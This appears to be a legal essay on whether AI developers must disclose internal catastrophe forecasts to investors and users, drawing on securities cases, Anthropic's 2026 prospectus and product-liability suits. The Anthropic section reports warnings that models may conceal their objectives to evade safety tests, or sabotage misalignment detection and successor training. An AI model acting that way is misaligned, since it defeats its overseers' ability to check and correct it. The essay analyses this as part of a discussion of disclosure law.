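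The Ninth Circuit followed *Alphabet* in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* sets out the background. In 2015, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data about Facebook users. Facebook confirmed internally that the firm had obtained data in violation of Facebook's policies, but didn't publish that finding. In February 2017, its annual report warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation". When the scale of the misuse became public in March 2018, Facebook's share price fell almost 18% within a week.

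The trial judge dismissed the investors' claims over these warnings, partly because the 2015 article had already made the misuse public. The appeals court said this reasoning "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew", according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023). The SEC had brought a similar case, alleging that Facebook's hypothetical wording created a false impression, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle it.

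The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Facebook, argues that risk factors are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. Judge Bumatay argued similarly in his partial dissent. This is plausible for a list of general hazards, but less so when a company knows that the event it is warning about has already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 after oral argument without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands. Lawyers disagree about which side's position differs from that of other courts. The Department of Justice called the main decision supporting Facebook an outlier, while the subtitle of *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* (Kocinski, 2025) uses that word for the Ninth Circuit's approach.

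None of these rulings treats a risk as having materialized just because the company privately thought it was likely. In both *Alphabet* and *Facebook*, the alleged exposure or misuse of data had happened before the company issued its warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected claims over Facebook's warnings about security breaches and losing the public's trust because the investors hadn't alleged that those risks had materialized. On this reasoning, an event that a company considers 90% likely is still a risk until it happens.

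It can be hard to say when the event has happened, though. A dangerous ability might first appear in testing, then be used in an attack, and the developer might lose money only later. The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Facebook* suggests that a warning about dangerous abilities arriving before safeguards could become misleading at the testing stage. The Third Circuit took a narrower view in *Williams v. Globus Medical* (2017). A medical-device maker had warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales, when it had already dropped one. The court held that the relevant risk was lower sales, and the investors had not shown that sales were suffering when the company gave the warning.

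Silence about a forecast may be unlawful even before the event happens if the forecast is close to certainty. In a 1996 case about Prudential, a federal judge in New York compared an inadequate warning to telling a hiker about a possible ditch while knowing "with near certainty that the Grand Canyon lies one foot away". A 90% forecast might qualify as near certainty, but a 40% forecast would not. An investor could also make the simpler argument that a company tells a half-truth when it says an event "could" happen but privately thinks it "probably will".

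### Vague praise and defined terms

Some statements are too vague to support a claim. Courts call them puffery, meaning general or promotional language that no reasonable investor would rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of an investor suit on this ground. The suit concerned a health insurer's general statements that it had policies for complying with the law, and regulators later found serious violations. Pao, Brien and Quinn note in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that courts often treat generalized statements about safety as puffery too. So a developer probably faces little risk under securities law for saying "we take safety seriously", even if its internal forecasts are grim.

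The more precise a statement is, the easier it is to prove false. This mattered in *Shamoon v. General Motors*, which concerned Cruise, a driverless-car company majority-owned by GM. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. GM's investors sued, alleging that the companies and their executives had exaggerated what the technology could do and concealed the dragging.

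In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, in a ruling FindLaw publishes as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. At that stage she had to assume that the investors' allegations were true.

She dismissed most of the claims about the phrase "fully driverless". The investors alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 remote workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. But GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant the car had no safety driver, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote operators. Reading the statements in context, as Langevoort recommends, therefore helped the defendants.

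Cruise's executives had also said that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy. An engineering society defines a Level 4 system as one that performs the entire driving task within its operating conditions and brings the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. The judge held that these facts could make the executives' claims false.

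The investors failed to show that it was false to call Cruise's cars "safer than a human driver", because they described many errors by the cars but gave no figures on human drivers for comparison. Their claims over statements that Cruise could already run a commercial robotaxi business without further research survived, but only because the defendants challenged those claims too late.

Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain language, because courts can measure a technical term against its definition. This is sensible legal advice, but it gives developers a reason to be vague about safety. AI companies have their own technical terms, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A claim that a model falls below that level would be much easier to test than a claim that it is safe.

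### What executives knew

Scienter, meaning intent or recklessness, is often harder to show than falsity. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, an investor's complaint must allege facts supporting a strong inference of scienter, one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, recklessness usually requires several obvious warning signs. Courts there may consider whether a company's internal reports differed from its public statements, so a pessimistic internal forecast could be valuable evidence.

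But the evidence has to reach the people responsible for the statement. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board, received updates on its technology and spoke weekly with Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive. Judge Kumar found this insufficient because nothing in the complaint suggested that Barra had seen the specific facts that contradicted "Level 4". Ammann had said that the cars could operate without "a human in the loop", which was plausibly false, but the investors hadn't linked him to data on remote operators either.

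The result was different for Kyle Vogt, Ammann's successor, and Wayne West, the chief operating officer. According to the complaint, they received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, and staff briefed them on the most serious safety assessments. The judge contrasted these allegations with a failed suit against Tesla, in which the investors hadn't identified documents showing that Elon Musk knew the company's software fell short of his claims.

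The investors cited complaints submitted to California's Department of Motor Vehicles to support their claim that the cars performed badly. They also alleged that Cruise's leaders had pressed staff to withhold damaging safety information from regulators. After the crash, Cruise told the media that the car had stopped on impact, although it had told some regulators about the dragging. It withheld the full video from other regulators. The judge saw no legitimate reason for this and treated it as one sign of scienter.

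Pao and colleagues go further and write that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for both falsity and scienter. That somewhat overstates the record's importance in the accident claims. The defendants didn't dispute that the statements about the crash were misleading, and the strongest evidence of intent came from a law firm's investigation, which Cruise had commissioned. The firm found that Vogt had insisted on approving every media statement, and that he and other executives kept to the incomplete account after learning about the dragging. Still, a company that describes a danger to a regulator can't easily claim later that it didn't know about it.

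The ruling also shows that a statement doesn't need to be addressed to investors. The judge held that Cruise's comments to the press were connected to trading in GM shares because analysts would have used them to value the company. A safety promise on a public company's website could be connected to trading in its shares for the same reason.

In February 2026, Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that this was because Cruise's executives, not GM's, had made the statements about commercial readiness that were still at issue. The ruling didn't end the claims against Cruise and its former executives, although Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers, describes a "full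 dismissal". The investors asked the judge in late May to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* reports that Cruise opposes this and argues that the lead investors lack standing to sue. No court has decided whether the investors' allegations are true.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

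The 1995 Act also gives companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. One branch protects a forecast that the company identifies as forward-looking and accompanies with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the actual result materially different. Another branch protects a forecast unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. For a statement by a company, an executive officer who made or approved it must have known this. Recklessness, which is normally enough for scienter, isn't enough. A separate provision protects immaterial forecasts.

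A company needs to satisfy only one branch. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Cutera* (2010) that if the cautionary language is good enough, the speaker's state of mind doesn't matter. In principle, this could protect an executive who publishes a forecast they privately disbelieve.

Much therefore depends on what makes a warning meaningful. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss a suit against a medical-products company because it couldn't yet tell whether the company's warnings covered the risks it had considered important at the time. An internal forecast could help show which risks a company considered important. If a developer's staff thought late safeguards were the greatest threat to a launch, a warning that mentioned only competition and regulation might not be meaningful. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Harman* (2015) that a warning also isn't meaningful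 if it describes an existing problem as a mere possibility.

The safe harbor doesn't protect statements about the present just because they appear beside a forecast. If a developer says "our safeguards work today and will work on our next model", only the claim about the next model is forward-looking. Even when the safe harbor protects a forecast from private suits, the SEC can still bring a case over it.

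Congress excluded from the safe harbor forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering and forecasts by companies that don't have to file regular reports with the SEC. A private AI developer therefore can't use the safe harbor when it raises money privately or first sells shares to the public. It would have to rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can prevent a forecast from misleading investors. The judge's Grand Canyon example in the Prudential case describes a limit on this doctrine.

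### Lab A at 5%, 40% and 90%

Lab A's website states that safeguards will be in place before any model can break into well-defended networks unaided. This is a specific claim about which will come first, so it isn't puffery. If Lab A is private, it has no public share price to reflect the statement, so investors would normally have to show that they read the statement, or received the same assurance from Lab A, and relied on it when buying.

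Suppose first that the forecasters put the chance of the ability arriving before the safeguards at 5%. A claim would probably fail, because Lab A would have good grounds for confidence and a reasonable investor knows that plans sometimes go wrong. But the forecast covers only the next model, while the website refers to any such model. If Lab A faced an independent 5% risk with each of its next five models, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An investor might expect to hear about a risk of that size. However, the risks would probably not be independent, because safeguards built for one model could protect the next.

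At 40%, the outcome is uncertain, so an executive might honestly believe the statement. But the statement sounds much surer than the forecast, which came from the people Lab A employs to make such forecasts. Unlike the junior attorney in *Omnicare*, they aren't a small minority disagreeing with better-qualified colleagues. An investor would have a plausible half-truth claim if the executive who approved the website had read the forecast, but would probably struggle to prove scienter if the forecast never left the forecasting team.

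Lab A might instead write "we aim to have safeguards in place first, but there is a substantial chance that we will not". That would probably make it lawful to leave out a forecast of 40%. "We believe safeguards will be in place" would help less, because investors could still expect the belief to reflect what Lab A's own forecasters had found.

If the forecasters put the chance at 90% and the executives accept their estimate, Lab A is telling investors something it expects to be false. Calling the statement an opinion would not help, because nobody responsible for it would hold that opinion. A warning that safeguards "may" be late would also understate what Lab A knew. If Lab A instead promised to halt training until the safeguards were ready, the main question is whether it intended to keep that promise. The Supreme Court held in *Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001)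 that a seller can commit fraud by selling a security with a promise it secretly intends not to honor. Executives who sincerely rejected the 90% estimate would have a better defense, but they would need to explain why they had better evidence than their forecasters.

The estimate could also rise from 5% to 90% after Lab A published the statement. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a forecast that was reasonable when it was made. But if Lab A then sent new investors to the same page, a court could treat this as repeating the statement while knowing the higher estimate.

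## What have AI companies told investors about catastrophic risk?

In the prospectus for its first public share sale, in autumn 2026, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. It apparently gave no estimate of how likely this was, although its chief executive and one of its leading safety researchers had publicly put the chance at 10% or more. No court has considered whether omitting such an estimate makes the prospectus misleading.

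### The weeks before the prospectus

Anthropic and OpenAI had both made preliminary filings to go public by June. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.

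Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*). The remark doesn't identify any particular forecast, so it would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. He said the risk from current models was low, citing Anthropic's risk report, but he was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build increasingly capable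 successors.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate of the likelihood of an unprecedented event. State of AI calls it "a considered guess" and notes that some serious researchers put the risk near zero. His remark about the plan, however, describes the company's present position and comes from someone responsible for the work.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both claims could be true even if Hubinger was right, since a company can lead its industry and still lack a plan for superintelligence. City AM also quoted another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who was speaking for himself and not for the company. Marks said AI developers think that what they are building "could cause human extinction", and that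 they carry on partly because of commercial pressure.

That weekend, OpenAI paused its plans to go public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment" to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If OpenAI revives its plans to go public, its lawyers will have to write risk factors consistent with his statement.

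Barmann expected Anthropic to pause too, but it went ahead.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, became public on October 26. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

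The company also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. As a result, it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. If a model can hide its aims during a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how the model will behave later, and any internal forecast that relies on such tests is also less reliable.

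A related warning is that a misaligned model could undermine Anthropic's work to detect misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. This could happen because Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

Anthropic says that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may not have enough capacity to pay for the harm from a catastrophic incident. This is one of the more concrete warnings for shareholders, because the company would have to pay uninsured claims from its own assets.

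Anthropic also discloses a risk much like the one in Lab A's forecast. The company says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). It also says that AI that contributes to its research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

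The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote don't give a probability for any of these events. Reporters would probably have put a company's estimate of the odds of extinction in their headlines, so its absence from the coverage suggests that the prospectus doesn't contain one.

Anthropic disclosed the direction of one internal forecast. When it amended the registration statement on November 2 to add its third-quarter results, it also added a sentence about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this language was new.

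This appears to be the threshold that Anthropic meets as soon as it expects the pace of AI progress to double. If so, the word "imminently" is awkward, and the sentence makes sense only if the company's estimates pointed toward a doubling that the company did not yet expect. An investor who later sued would want to see those estimates.

On November 10, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept that range a week later. The company sold 980 million shares at $83, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares began trading on November 19 and closed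 that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Investors have little to gain from suing under Section 11 while the shares trade above the $83 offer price, because they can measure their losses from no more than that price.

### Are the warnings enough?

Anthropic has a good argument that it met its obligations. Item 105 requires a company to explain its material risks but not to estimate their probabilities. Anthropic named the worst possible outcome and disclosed that some of its own people are worried about it. The best-known estimates were also public before the sale. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to Ortutay, Amodei also warned in September that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize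 the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months.

An investor could hardly claim that Amodei hid his estimate, because he made it public himself. But publicity doesn't always make up for an omission. In the *Facebook* case, a newspaper report wasn't enough because it hadn't shown what the company had privately confirmed.

Publishing one official number could also mislead investors. Hubinger's estimate is for the death of all humans within ten years, while Amodei's range, as Nolan reports it, has no time limit. Neither seems to be an agreed company forecast. Under *Omnicare*, a precise figure would imply that the company had investigated carefully, but nobody has a tested method for estimating the odds of extinction.

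The opposing argument is that investors learn too little from the word "could", which is accurate whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in four. An investor who reads it repeatedly in 93 pages of risk factors, alongside warnings about losing staff and opposition to data centers, may assume that extinction is a remote possibility that lawyers felt obliged to mention. If the executives responsible for the document privately think the chance is above 10%, that impression is wrong.

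Zvi Mowshowitz, who has also analyzed Anthropic's risk reports, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk in its prospectus only briefly and in the passive voice, and downplays the danger "quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

He also identifies recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. This makes Hubinger's caveat less reassuring. Current models may be safe, but people who bought shares in November were largely paying for future models, and Hubinger was concerned about the process Anthropic plans to use to build them.

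A half-truth claim would probably be stronger if it focused on the lack of a plan rather than the undisclosed risk estimate. Courts are reluctant to make companies publish forecasts, but whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is a present fact. If it has none, a warning that progress "could" outpace its safeguards might resemble the warnings in *Alphabet* and *Facebook*, which described existing problems as hypothetical.

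The comparison has limits, because Anthropic can say that it hasn't built a superintelligence and still has time to work out a plan. Its other executives may disagree with Hubinger about what counts as a plan. A court would give his view more weight than a junior employee's because he leads the relevant research, but investors would still have to show that nothing in the risk factors conveys the same information. The warning about progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" comes close to conveying it.

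The November amendment could help either side. It shows that Anthropic told investors about an internal forecast before the sale, in words clear enough to alarm them. But after disclosing one forecast, the company would find it harder to argue that every other internal estimate was too tentative to mention.

State of AI had predicted this dilemma in September. Adopting the language of Anthropic's staff would give plaintiffs' lawyers a signed admission that the company's product might be catastrophically dangerous, but softening that language would leave one of its senior researchers on record contradicting it. Anthropic compromised by naming the existential risk and explaining many of the consequences in terms of reputation, regulation and liability.

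### A risk that leaves no one to sue

In February, Ervine (2026) asked in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* who could sue after AI caused human extinction. Risk factors exist to describe what makes an investment risky and to protect the company from lawsuits, but both purposes depend on investors and courts still existing.

Human extinction would destroy the value of every asset at once, so a 10% chance of it gives an investor no reason to sell shares in Anthropic and buy shares in a supermarket. State of AI wrote that a warning about extinction would be either the most material risk factor ever filed or "a category error", and that competent lawyers could argue either position.

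Investors can lose money long before human extinction, or in a disaster that almost everyone survives. Suppose a company's internal estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose from 2% to 20% and the document leaked. Regulators might stop the company from releasing its next model, and customers and insurers might leave. The share price would fall, and shareholders could sue even though no catastrophe had happened. They would need to prove that the forecast mattered to the business, which they could do without estimating the financial cost of extinction.

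Ervine reached a similar answer, partly as a joke, after searching existing filings. She found companies warning that AI could have broad effects on society, which might harm their reputations. In effect, she wrote, investors could lose money if people came to believe that a company's AI might destroy humanity. Anthropic makes this point more seriously, warning that a major safety incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business.

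This approach makes extinction risk relevant to securities law, but it covers only harm that affects the share price. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. He argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, just as speculative railway manias led to the first. Direct Message News similarly argues that the law required Anthropic to warn people buying its shares, who could choose whether to take the risk, but nobody asked the rest of the public whether they accepted it.

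### What other companies disclose

Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The second longest in that comparison, from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, were 50,400 words. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while those of SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, fill 38 of more than 250. But length is a poor measure of candor. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they plan to go public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). Readers can also miss an important warning more easily in a long document.

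Most listed companies write far less about AI. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 US public companies filed for the years 2020 to 2024. They found over 110,000 matches for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand, and all but two were about AI.

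The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, with most of the growth after 2022. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. The average company wrote 2.7 distinct sentences about AI risk in 2024.

A keyword search can't show whether those sentences were useful, so the researchers also read 444 risk statements from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed US technology firms. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. Companies also wrote about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI. Many statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the findings offer little evidence about how developers handle forecasts of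 catastrophe.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier studies that found companies often under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators intervened. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers disagree about whether the quality of their disclosures improved.

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. Under its previous chair, Gary Gensler, it repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what they do with AI. It also asked them to define what they meant by AI, describe risks specific to their own business and have evidence for their claims. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests to the agency, recommended new guidance that would have companies define AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations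 and customers. Paul Atkins, the current chair, responded that existing rules based on materiality already cover AI, and cautioned against writing a new requirement for every new development.

The committee focused mainly on how companies use AI. A frontier developer could follow the committee's recommendation in full, describing its board's oversight and the effects of AI on its business, without revealing how likely it thinks its next model is to cause a catastrophe.

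## Who must be warned of a danger the developer foresees?

Under tort law, a company must usually warn users of its product about serious dangers that they wouldn't expect and that the company knows or should know about. It has to warn strangers much less often, mainly when it can tell who is at risk or when it created the danger. An internal risk forecast can help prove what a developer knew. But many forecasts concern models that nobody can use yet, and the people at risk may be unable to act on a warning.

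State courts make most tort law, so the answer varies by state. California's rulings matter especially because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

### What users can expect

An injured user can sue over a missing warning for negligence, strict product liability, or both. To prove negligence under California's standard jury instructions, the user must show that the maker knew or should have known of the danger, that users would not have realized it, and that a reasonable maker would have warned them.

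Strict liability instead depends on the product, which must have had a risk that was known or knowable when the maker sold it. That risk must have made foreseeable use substantially dangerous in a way ordinary users would not recognize. Sensible reasons for giving no warning are not a defense.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court explained that a manufacturer might reasonably choose not to warn of a danger if its own tests contradict the findings of other scientists. A negligence claim would then fail, but a strict liability claim could still succeed. An AI developer could be in the same position if its forecasters honestly dismissed a danger that outside researchers had established.

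In both kinds of claim, the user must also prove that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. Some states presume that people heed warnings, but a California appeals court declined to adopt that presumption in 2010. The burden of proof could be a serious obstacle for users of AI systems if the warning would have been a line in terms of service that few people read.

### What the maker knew or could have known

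Courts have judged manufacturers by what they knew, by what they could have known and, for a short time in New Jersey, by what people learned only later. The leading cases concern asbestos, which injured workers for decades before manufacturers put warnings on it.

An internal forecast is most useful for proving actual knowledge. If staff described a danger in writing and sent the document to the executives who approved the release, a jury doesn't have to infer what the company knew. Even a forecast that put the chance of harm below 50% can prove knowledge, because warnings are about risks, and a company can know of a 10% risk of serious injury as surely as a 90% one.

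A forecast can still be too speculative to require a warning. In *Finn v. G. D. Searle* (1984), a case about a prescription drug, the California Supreme Court reasoned that if makers had to warn of every possible risk, however thin the evidence, doctors would give less attention to the warnings that mattered. An estimate that a company used to schedule its safeguards is probably not too speculative to require a warning, though one researcher's guess might be.

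A maker can also be liable for a danger it never noticed. Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until asbestosis, a lung disease, disabled him in 1969. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held the insulation's makers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products as thoroughly as the danger warranted. None had tested how their products affected insulation workers. On this reasoning, a developer cannot defend itself by saying it never made a forecast if a competent expert in its position would have seen the danger. Companies may still have reasons to avoid finding out.

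Under *Anderson*, California makers are strictly liable only for risks that they knew of or could have discovered from the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the time. A forecast that only one company has seen is not generally recognized, but it could help a plaintiff show that the danger was knowable, because the company's staff identified it with the methods then available. A plaintiff might also use one developer's leaked forecast against a rival that had similar models and test results. The rival would answer that forecasters often disagree, and that one team's judgment doesn't establish what the field knew.

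New Jersey went furthest. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos makers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products, and the state's supreme court held that this was no defense. It reasoned that the makers could spread the cost of injuries among everyone who benefited from the products, that liability would encourage safety research, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

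The court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, which concerned an antibiotic that had discolored a child's teeth. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances and held that a maker is liable only for dangers it knew or could have known about. But it required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available, which a developer could hardly do for a danger its own staff had forecast.

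Under all the current standards, the important date is when the maker supplied the product. By the time a company releases a model, its forecast about that model may be a year old, and the company will have tested the finished model since then. If those tests found the dangerous ability, they are stronger evidence than the forecast. If thorough tests found nothing, the company can argue it had good reason to stop believing the forecast.

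### Dangers discovered after release

A maker may also have to warn people about a product they already own. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the case law in volumes called Restatements, which bind a court only if it adopts them. Section 10 of its Restatement on products liability, published in 1998, makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

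- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- The warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers would meet the middle two conditions more easily than most manufacturers, because it has an account for each customer and can message them all within minutes. But a developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, may not know who is using it.

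For example, a developer might forecast that within six months attackers will be able to hijack its coding assistant and steal passwords from the companies that use it. Those companies could restrict what the assistant can access, so a court that follows Section 10 might well require a warning. The court would also want to know why the developer didn't fix the assistant, since a company that controls its product after the sale can often remove the danger instead of warning customers about it.

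Section 10 applies to products the seller has already supplied, so it would not cover a forecast about the next model. Some states don't recognize any duty to warn after a sale.

### Are AI systems products?

Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, did the most to change this.

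Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it and that its design contributed to his suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, assuming for the moment that the allegations were true. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as a lack of age checks, rather than claims about the "ideas or expressions" within it.

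In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is strong for a chatbot, which produces only words, but weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a network, because the harm comes from the commands it runs, not from anyone reading them.

Judge Conway also held that the companies owed users a duty of care. She wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations that defendants were aware of the inherent risks" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because of a single allegation, that Garcia would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

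Her ruling on Google shows that an internal concern can help support a claim at this early stage. Character.AI's founders had developed a chatbot at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. The judge found that this could support an inference that Google actually knew, years later, that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman points out that the judge couldn't yet consider what either company had done about the concern since 2021. The employees also hadn't estimated how often users would be harmed, so a developer's numerical forecast about its own product would be much stronger evidence.

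No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge refused to certify an immediate appeal, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so future claimants may struggle to collect from it even if they win.

Other courts have not settled whether AI systems are products. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal suit in San Francisco, without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. In the European Union, the 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

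An American plaintiff who loses this argument can still sue in negligence, which doesn't require a product. An internal forecast may then be even more useful, because the plaintiff must prove that the company behaved unreasonably.

### Ignored warnings in the suits against OpenAI

In February 2026, a state judge in San Francisco coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review counts twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing.

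Some of these suits cite internal warnings about the product in general. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing for the model GPT-4o into one week. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, the complaint quotes a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. Jan Leike posted it publicly on May 17, 2024, just after he resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety research and four days after the company launched GPT-4o. It can't show what OpenAI knew at the launch, though it might support a claim that the company should have acted afterward. It also describes the company's priorities, not any particular danger to users. An internal estimate of how many users the model would harm would be far more specific.

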